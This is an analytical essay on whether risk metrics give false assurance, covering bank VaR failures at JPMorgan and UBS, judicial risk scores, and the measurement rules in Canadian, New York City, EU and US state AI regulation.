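The measure that produced the $6.3bn figure came from the new capital rules. It estimated the loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year in a thousand, and it had roughly tripled since early January. The CIO suspected an error. The bank's modelling specialists replied that the measure had risen because the portfolio had grown by about $33bn between the two calculations. The final loss was almost exactly the estimated amount, though partly by luck, because the traders kept adding to their positions in March.

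### Were JPMorgan's managers misled?

Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, told the Senate in 2013 that the new model had significantly understated the risks and that this had undermined her oversight. That would be a case of false assurance, and the explanation has some merit. Nobody has shown that the spreadsheet error was deliberate, and the traders had argued, perhaps sincerely, that the old model exaggerated their risk.

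But the managers wanted a lower number before the model produced one. The bank's review found some evidence that its model reviewers had been rushed under pressure, and they approved the model despite problems they had noticed. Executives then accepted a figure that had halved overnight, while the CIO's risk staff dismissed one that had tripled. People who simply trusted the numbers would have accepted both. Ten years later, Silicon Valley Bank similarly lowered its measured interest-rate risk by changing an assumption about deposits.

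The daily profit figures were also wrong. The Senate report found that traders had begun valuing their positions at whichever plausible prices made the losses look smallest. By mid-March, one trader's private spreadsheet recorded $432m of losses that the official figures left out. US prosecutors charged two of the traders in 2013 and dropped the case in 2017. Whatever the traders intended, the figures put anyone who relied on them at a disadvantage that better judgement could not have fixed.

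Investors have the strongest claim to have been misled, because JPMorgan gave them the halved VaR without telling them about the breaches or the change of model. In its quarterly report of 10 May, the bank also stated that its disclosure controls were effective, as the SEC noted in a later order against it. That summer the bank corrected its first-quarter results and reported a material weakness in its controls.

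It is less certain that a correct VaR would have prevented the loss. *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* (*Risk.net*) reported that experts disagreed over whether VaR had been an "innocent bystander" or had contributed to the loss. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, even the corrected VaR of $129m implies that the portfolio's value would typically change by only about $0.9bn over six months. The old model would not have predicted a loss of $6.2bn, but it would have kept the CIO over its limit, and someone would have had to decide whether to raise the limit again or make the traders stop.

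A different limit did eventually have this effect. On 23 March, Drew learned that the CIO had exceeded its limit on how much it could lose from a 10% rise in the cost of credit insurance. Metrick reports that she immediately halted trading in the portfolio. Exceeding the limit prompted the right decision, but the portfolio was already too large to sell quickly, and most of the loss came afterwards.

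### UBS and the risk that used up no limit

UBS, a Swiss bank, is a clearer case of managers who believed their numbers. It wrote down about $42.8bn in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities linked to American mortgages. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on what had gone wrong. The regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's account of the causes in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

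UBS's largest single loss came from the holdings that looked safest. The bank bundled mortgage securities and sold claims on the bundle in layers, with the lowest layer taking losses first. The top layer, called super senior, was rated AAA. Few investors wanted it because it paid so little interest, so UBS kept it. When the crisis began, UBS held $50bn of super senior securities, and it wrote them down by about $21.7bn.

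According to the shareholder report, a security's credit rating determined which past prices UBS's VaR model applied to it. The prices of AAA securities had barely moved in the previous five years, so even an unprotected super senior holding added little to VaR. The traders also bought protection for many of these holdings, often covering only losses up to 2% to 4% of the holding's value. The risk system treated these holdings as fully protected and gave them a VaR of zero. If a $1bn holding with 2% protection lost 10% of its value, the protection would cover $20m and UBS would lose the other $80m, on a position that had used none of its risk limit.

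The bank's behaviour suggests that its managers found this reassuring. They added to the super senior holdings in the second quarter of 2007, when the American housing market was already weakening, and considered asking for higher limits. In March 2007 a risk committee declined for the time being to cap the size of the bank's balance sheet. The Banking Commission attributed the losses partly to overconfidence in risk controls, and found no evidence that the people responsible for those controls had recognised the danger and ignored it. UBS was not reckless in general, and repeatedly refused requests for higher limits and for loans to heavily indebted companies, which were obviously risky.

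UBS also had other information. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* says that the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages in 2007 while its trading teams asked for more room. In Taleb's comparison, a pilot with a faulty altimeter would do better to look out of the window. The bank's decision-makers had these warnings to look at, but they preferred to rely on their risk metrics.

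A bank that has lost its shareholders' money would rather admit to an honest mistake than to greed, and Taleb had predicted that bankers would use VaR to present their losses that way. The Banking Commission agreed with the account, which makes it more credible, but the Commission also described an incentive. UBS lent to its own trading desks at the same favourable rates however risky their investments were. A desk could borrow cheaply, hold super senior securities that paid slightly more, and use almost none of its limit. The desk therefore had a reason to move into risks that VaR missed, while senior managers had a report that showed no problem. Risk displacement and false assurance probably reinforced each other.

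### How much a published VaR reveals

Banks' VaR disclosures contain information about risk, so a sensible reader has reason to pay attention to them. Philippe Jorion, who had defended VaR against Taleb, found in 2002 that the VaR that eight large banks disclosed for their trading between 1994 and 2000 predicted how much their trading income then varied. *How Banks' Value-at-Risk Disclosures Predict their Total and Priced Risk* (Liu, Ryan and Tan, 2004) confirmed the result in a larger sample. It also found that VaR helped to predict how volatile a bank's shares would be, and that VaR predicted better at technically sophisticated banks and in later years.

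Hirtle's *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk* examined the capital charge for market risk, the figure that regulation requires. When a bank's charge rose, its trading revenue usually became more volatile afterwards. But comparing the charges of two banks revealed little about which was riskier beyond what the size of their trading accounts already showed. An investor could therefore use the charge to follow one bank's risk over time but not to choose between banks.

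Other results are less favourable. Christophe Pérignon and Daniel Smith reported in 2010 that historical simulation, the method most banks used, produced VaR figures that contained very little information about future volatility. James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń, economists at the Federal Reserve, found the same swing as Begley and colleagues, from too few exceptions before the financial crisis to too many during it, and showed that the later exceptions clustered on days close together. They also tested a standard statistical formula, available at the time, on the banks' own trading results. The formula gives more weight to recent days, and it adapted much better than the banks' models, which were slow to react.

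These findings are compatible, because a figure can follow changes in risk and still be too high or too low. Suppose a bank's VaR should be $20m, $40m and $60m in three successive quarters, but it reports $10m, $20m and $30m. The reported figures predict the changes in volatility perfectly, and each is half what it should be. A reader can learn something useful by asking why VaR has tripled, but would be badly wrong to take $30m as a safe amount to lose.

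Goldman Sachs seems to have read its figures in the first way. Joe Nocera reported in the New York Times in 2009 that the bank's risk measures, including VaR, began to look slightly odd in December 2006, and that its mortgage desk lost money ten days in a row. The finance chief called a meeting to find out why, and the bank decided to reduce its exposure to mortgages. That decision is not in doubt, though Nocera heard the account from people it makes look good.

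None of the statistical studies observed what readers did with VaR. They show that investors could have learned from it, not that they did.

### Kentucky's judges and the risk score

Courts offer a much larger sample of decisions than banks do. After an arrest in Kentucky, an official adds up points for things such as pending charges and past failures to appear in court, and the total puts the defendant in a low, moderate or high risk group. For years judges could choose whether to consult this score, but a law of June 2011 required them to consider it when setting bail. The law also made release without a money payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, as the economist Alex Albright explains in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Judges could still demand money, but had to give a reason.

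In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, law professor Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the change. The share of defendants whom judges released without requiring money rose by 13 percentage points within months, according to The Intercept (2020). The share released before trial by any route rose much less, presumably because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased.

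By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the 13-point change had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

Many of Kentucky's judges overrode the default, as the law allowed. This is close to the opposite of false assurance, since judges who relied too heavily on the score would have kept releasing nearly everyone it rated as low-risk. *Judging Risk* cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, similarly departed from up to 66% of officials' recommendations to release defendants.

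One likely reason is that judges get more blame for wrongly releasing a defendant than for wrongly jailing one. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the newspapers may report it, but nobody will ever know whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that elections make this worse, because judges who must win votes have reason to be harsh. Judges may also doubt the scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that a score that misrepresents risk can damage the legitimacy of the officials who use it.

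A judge can override a score without ignoring it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia, where judges received a risk score at sentencing. They later found that Virginia's score rated young offenders as high-risk, largely because of their age, but that judges were often lenient with them for the same reason. Those judges may have understood the score and thought that youth deserved mercy. Discretion can also be unfair. Albright found that Kentucky's judges overrode the default more often for black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white ones.

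The law's design makes it hard to say how much the scores themselves affected decisions. Judges could already see them before June 2011, so the jump may have come mainly from the new default and the duty to explain departures from it. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in 2013, partway through the decline. The safest reading is that a legal duty to consider a score changed decisions quickly, and that habit and incentives then undid much of the change.

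Bankers and judges had opposite incentives. At JPMorgan and UBS, a low figure let managers do what they already wanted to do. In Kentucky, judges who acted on a low score took a risk for which they might be blamed. In both places, people relied on the number most when it suited them. If this pattern is general, false assurance will be most common where a reassuring figure is also profitable, and it will be hard to separate from wishful thinking, as it was with the Nimrod.

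### Experiments with judges and investors

Experiments can remove some of this ambiguity by randomizing who sees a number. In a study by Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023), a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a pretrial risk score in randomly selected cases. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which is consistent with the results from the later years in Kentucky.

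Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (2020) gave 340 judges a description of an imaginary offender, with or without a risk assessment. The same assessment made judges less likely to choose prison when the offender was described as relatively well off, and more likely when the offender was described as poor. The score influenced the judges' decisions, but its effect depended on how they saw the offender. Because the case was imaginary, the judges may have been less careful, or more open to the score, than they would be in court.

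In finance, Daniel Goldstein and Taleb (2007) told investment professionals and finance students that a share moved by an average of 1% a day, up or down, and asked for the standard deviation of its daily returns. With normally distributed returns the answer is about 1.25%, but most people answered 1%. A VaR based on that answer would be a fifth too low. This shows that trained readers can misunderstand a risk number, but the participants had no money at stake and no decision to make.

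Almost no experiments have tested company directors or bank supervisors, the readers Taleb and Power worried about most. A researcher could show two groups of directors the same portfolio, give only one group its VaR, and see which group approved larger positions. This experiment would still leave out much of what happened at JPMorgan and UBS, where decisions took months and the people asking for approval had also helped produce the numbers.

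## AI risk scores and bias audits already required by law

Kentucky's judges received a risk score that an official had calculated. Under two newer mandates, the organisation that wants to use an automated system must assess it or have it assessed. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to score the risk of systems that automate decisions about the public. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to pay for a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software.

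An organisation can avoid such a rule by deciding that its system falls outside it, which is evasion of scope if the reason is a pretext. It can also comply fully and still produce a number that leaves out an important harm. This is narrow measurement, a fault in the metric that anyone can find by reading the rule. Narrow measurement leads to risk displacement only if the organisation responds to the metric by changing its behaviour in ways that increase the harm left unmeasured.

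### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make, or help officials to make, decisions affecting people's legal rights or interests, such as whether to pay unemployment benefits. Before launching one, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring. Answers to 65 questions add up to a risk score of at most 169 points:

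| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning safeguards such as consultation, data checks and ways to appeal. They are worth up to 77 points, and if a project earns at least 80% of those points, its risk score falls by 15%.

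The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project in one of four levels. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, an early review by the Secretariat's own staff, describe how the duties grow with the level:

| Duty | Levels |
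|---|---|
| Have outside experts review the system | II to IV |
| Tell the public that the decision is automated | II to IV |
| Explain each refusal of a benefit or service | II to IV |
| Leave the final decision to a person | III and IV |
| Have a contingency plan in case the system fails | III and IV |

### What one point can change

Consider a project with 92 risk points, which is 54% of the maximum and therefore Level III. Its safeguards earn 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, so it gets no deduction. With one more point it would reach 80.5%, and the deduction would apply:

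92 × 0.85 = 78.2 points, or 46% of 169

The project is now at Level II. The department no longer has to leave the final decision to a person or prepare a contingency plan, although the system is the same and its safeguards scored only one point more.

The deduction is all or nothing, much like the jump in a bank's capital multiplier after its fifth backtesting exception. Raising the mitigation score from 20 points to 60, or from 62 to 77, does not change the risk score. A department gains most from the 62nd point if its project is just above a boundary between levels. For example, the deduction moves a project with a risk score between about 86 and 100 from Level III to Level II.

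A department can also get a lower score when it does not know an answer. The Secretariat tells departments to answer every question, but to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for what it does not know, but it lowers the score on questions about risk. The average risk question is worth at most 2.6 points, so three unknown answers could take the same project from 92 points to about 84, just under 50%, and put it in Level II without any extra safeguards. A department can therefore gain by not investigating a risk, as a manager can by not looking hard for weak accounting controls.

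Departments must complete the questionnaire when design work begins and again before launch, when they should know more of the answers, and they must be ready to show evidence for them. But after the first attempt, a department can also see how far its project's score is from a threshold and read the reasons for that score on the results page.

These rules make gaming possible, but that is not evidence that anyone has gamed the score. A department that adds a real safeguard to earn its 62nd point has done something useful, even if the reward is out of proportion. Widespread gaming would probably be visible in the published results, such as in a cluster of projects with 62 or 63 mitigation points, or with risk scores just below a boundary. The main studies of the tool do not test for such clusters, and there would have been few assessments to check.

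### What the published assessments show

Canadian departments had published only five algorithmic impact assessments when Bitar and colleagues wrote their review. By August 2024 they had published 22, nearly half of them from the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*.

These are small numbers for a government that uses so much software. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined the federal register of AI systems, which first appeared in November 2025 and lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. The gap between 22 and 409 doesn't measure evasion, because about 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, many are still in development, and tasks such as summarising a document don't decide anyone's rights. When Bitar and colleagues wrote, the directive also excluded decisions about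 the government's own employees and systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020. They suggested that some institutions might not have heard of the directive. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking the rules at that point.

The best-known dispute over the directive's scope concerns Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications so that immigration officers can decide them faster. Lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and sent generic refusals. The immigration department replies that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. The directive's definition includes technology that only assists human judgement, so a spreadsheet tool could still fall under it. However, the department has used Chinook since 2018, before the directive existed, so it cannot have chosen the tool to avoid the questionnaire.

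The published assessments also vary in quality, as Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the tool, admitted to Kaye. Departments score themselves and do not have to consult the Secretariat's team. In the early years they often left the job to computer specialists, who might know little about law or human rights. This suggests that the uneven quality comes from inexperience at least as much as from strategy.

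Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, closely examined the assessment of a system that sorts Canadian visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers still make every refusal and the final decision on each application. The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its impact on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the system only sorts applications and makes positive findings. Only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so outsiders have little information to check such a rating against.

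Das and colleagues compared the assessment with more than 3,000 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, about 5% of which concerned visitor visas. Applicants wrote about job offers, weddings and a birth that depended on when a decision arrived. One said that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. The researchers argue that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm of waiting.

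This is a good example of narrow measurement. It is not displacement, since nobody has shown that the department made applicants wait longer because the questionnaire neglects delay. The posts don't show that the sorting system caused the delays. It may have shortened the wait for simple applications, and people whose visas arrive quickly have less reason to post. The rating isn't clearly underreporting either, because the department published its reasons and they are arguable.

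The published assessments have also been useful, whatever their scores, because immigration lawyers would otherwise know much less about the systems that sort their clients. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the process, told Kaye's organisation that he was surprised by how much the department published with one assessment. The document showed that travel history and country of origin affected how a system for youth work permits classified applicants.

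### A ratio with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers software that replaces or substantially assists an employer's judgement in screening candidates for jobs or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor works out a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

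impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool. The city's guidance confirms that the employer need not act on the result, as the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out.

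Local Law 144 attaches no penalty to a low ratio, but employers still have a reason to avoid publishing one, because rejected applicants can use the audit as evidence under other laws that forbid discrimination. The risk of federal enforcement has fallen since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone. But in December 2025, New York State wrote such claims into its human rights law.

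### Employers outside the law

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is the main study of how many employers published bias audits or notices to candidates. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

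The paper's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the lack of reports from the other 373 employers. An employer with no report might be breaking the law, might not use such software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software. The city's rules make it easy to decide this, because a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

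Some of those answers are surely correct, so the 5% figure is better evidence of how little the public can find out than of how many employers cheat. It also may not hold for other employers, because the sample consisted mainly of firms that hire Cornell graduates.

There is more direct evidence that some employers hide results. In a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed people who carry out these audits. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then decided not to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. They could not learn why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

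The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a poor result may therefore risk the fine rather than publish evidence against itself. This would explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, even though auditors told Groves that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold.

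The results look worse in a later, larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, published by 31 organisations and containing 116 separate audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

The two findings conflict less than they seem. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio were as likely to be low as in the earlier study, independently of the others, about two in five audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios also reflect chance in small groups. In 59% of the sets of results with a low ratio, there was no consistent pattern in which group did worse.

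### How an audit can miss bias

Publishing a ratio above 0.8 does not establish that a tool treats people equally, even if the employer has followed the rules.

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose that the tool in the earlier example also rejected 20 applicants of unstated sex. If all of them were women, the tool selected 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70 instead of 0.84. If half were women and half were men, the ratio is still 0.84. The ratio drops below 0.8 if at least 13 of the 20 were women.

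Gerchick and colleagues found missing data of this kind in 83% of audits, and in several, more applicants were left out than counted. Where they knew the number missing, they recalculated each ratio as if everyone missing belonged to the group in question. In the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% could have been below 0.8. Both percentages reflect uncertainty caused by missing data and are not estimates of how many tools are biased.

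Using the median as the audit's cutoff causes a different problem for tools that give scores, because few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 46% of that group and 54% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 4% of the lower-scoring group and 6% of the other, and the ratio is 0.66. The audit would still report 0.85, whatever cutoff the employer used.

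An auditor who lacks enough real data may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports were based on test data. One audit gave imaginary applicants random scores, and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither audit reveals much about how the tool treats real people. Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that reports published by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies probably contained results from the same analysis of software made by the vendor HireVue. A job applicant reading one of these reports could not tell how much of the data came from the company that published it.

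Some firms nevertheless presented the results as evidence that the tools were unbiased. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A vendor wrote that its audit had made sure no bias influenced its screening features. These statements could give readers false assurance, but neither study tested what applicants or employers believed after reading them. Few applicants have probably read an audit report, since trained students often failed to find one in half an hour. Employers who buy the software are more likely to read these claims, and they have a reason to want favorable results.

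### How the city checked the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

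Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Nobody has established that all 17 possible breaches were violations. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the Comptroller's result covers only companies that had at least tried to comply.

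The department relied mainly on complaints to find the rest, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report made-up breaches, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Fixing the helpline would have limited value, because rejected candidates seldom know whether software made the decision or how much weight the employer gave the software.

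The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had done little to look for any. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more carefully and to ask for demonstrations of the software, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

That may change under new leadership. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a new commissioner arrived early in the year, and the department warned companies in the autumn about harmful uses of algorithms. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. In September the commissioner announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The largest new case ended in a $131.5m settlement with the delivery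 company DoorDash over workers' pay, but WilmerHale lists no penalty under Local Law 144.

The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires employers to notify candidates instead of auditing the software. Courts there may consider voluntary bias testing, which gives employers some reason to test. Illinois has required employers to give notice since January 2026 and prohibits them from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Neither state makes employers publish a ratio, so employers have less reason to make one look better, but outsiders will also have less to examine.

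### Has the audit law moved the risk elsewhere?

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This is the clearest sign of displacement in the research on either mandate, though it rests on a single employer's explanation. The employer's candidates in the city are now assessed by human recruiters, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters' bias. Whether the change hurt anyone depends on whether the recruiters are more biased than the software was, which nobody has measured.

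Displacement could also occur inside the software, where it is less visible. The law requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity, and almost none of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined covered other characteristics, so a vendor might raise those ratios with changes that happen to disadvantage older or disabled candidates. To detect this, a researcher would need to know how those candidates fared before and after the change. Employers did not have to publish selection rates for anyone before July 2023, and they still do not have to publish them by age or disability.

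## Risk thresholds and safety cases for the most capable AI models

An auditor of hiring software can count the applicants whom the software selected and rejected. AI developers have no similar count for the dangers of advanced AI that worry governments most, such as help with building a biological weapon, because they have to judge those dangers before any harm occurs. Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for the computation used to train a model, which developers can count, and have largely left developers to choose how they measure the danger itself.

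### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their capabilities rival the most advanced available and could cause large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. It must also test the model and assess and reduce the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* dates this duty from August 2025. The Act prescribes no score or scale for those risks.

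A code of practice fills in the details, but companies can choose whether to sign it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, though not conclusive evidence of it. Before releasing a model, a signatory goes through several steps for each risk:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could lead to harm.
2. Test the model and gather other evidence.
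3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
4. Compare the result with risk tiers that the company set in advance.
5. If the risk is too high, add safeguards and assess it again.

The estimate can be a number, a grade or a description in words, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, but each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It argues that fixing the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. The protection is partial, because a signatory may update its framework between releases if it records what changed and why.

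California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of the duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m. These developers must publish a framework describing how they set and apply their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also summarise their risk assessments and the results when they release a covered model.

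SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly in numbers, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. These figures set how severe the harm must be, but the developer does not have to estimate how likely it is.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their methods "in detail" and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows.

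| | Compute trigger | What the developer must produce | Must it put a number on the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Tests of the model and an assessment of its risks | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same models | Risk estimates, compared with tiers that the company sets | No, but the tiers must be measurable |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A published account of its thresholds and methods, with summaries of results | No |
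| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10²⁶ | The same, in more detail | No |

None of the three laws requires a safety case either. Compute is the only figure here that even loosely resembles a mandated risk metric, since it measures the computation used to train a model rather than the harm the model could cause.

California and New York make a developer's own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1m per violation in California, and up to $3m for repeat violations in New York. A $1m penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500m. The penalty also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "consider further safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to stop at a specific test score. But both states also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk,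 and the public can at least criticize a vague framework.

### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the Act's presumption applies.

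Compute suits lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training begins, but its link to danger is indirect. A recital to the AI Act, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, describes compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities at the time the Act took effect. As technology improves, the link weakens, and a fixed threshold can cover too many models or too few.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced.

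The threshold in California's SB 53 could miss a leading model if better methods let a developer build one with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The law requires a report on catastrophic risk only for models above the threshold, so publishing one for that model would be voluntary.

Both errors can grow at once, because cheaper computing lets more companies cross a fixed threshold while better algorithms let the leading ones achieve more below it. Suppose that each year a given capability needs only a third of the computation it needed the year before. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take 10²⁶ in the second and about 3 × 10²⁵ in the third, so it would drop out of California's definition without becoming any less dangerous.

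### Overtaken or evaded?

Dangerous models can end up below a threshold because algorithms have improved or because companies have evaded the threshold. Better algorithms save money, so companies would want them under any law, and a powerful model below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of evasion.

A company could evade the threshold by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. It could also do some of the work in ways that the definition does not clearly cover. The EU's recital counts the computation used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 counts the original training run and later modifications but does not mention such data, so a developer might spend heavily on a large model and then train a smaller one on its output.

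If developers limited training computation to avoid SB 53's requirements, a new cluster of models would appear just below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after it passed in September 2025. Outsiders would struggle to detect this cluster because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computation they used.

An outdated threshold needs a new number. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the Act's threshold when technological progress makes this necessary, and lets it classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. The official text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. A new number would do less to prevent evasion, because companies could aim just below it too. To prevent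 evasion, lawmakers would have to count more kinds of computation or test what models can do.

### Building a risk model

A test of what a model can do does not measure risk. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this their main criticism of current practice. They argue that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at capability scores, which should be an input to a risk model that estimates the likelihood and severity of harm.

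They define risk modelling as two connected tasks. The modeller first builds a scenario, a chain of causes that leads from a hazard to a harm, and then estimates the probability of each step and the size of the loss. Suppose that the hazard is a model that can help criminals attack power companies. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
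| Attempted attacks a year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then reaching the control systems | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then causing a blackout | 25% | 25% |
| Expected blackouts a year | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Expected loss, at $20m per blackout | $20m | $67.5m |

The model adds $47.5m a year to expected losses. If the number of attempts had stayed at 200, it would have added $25m. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from more criminals deciding to try, which no test of the model can measure.

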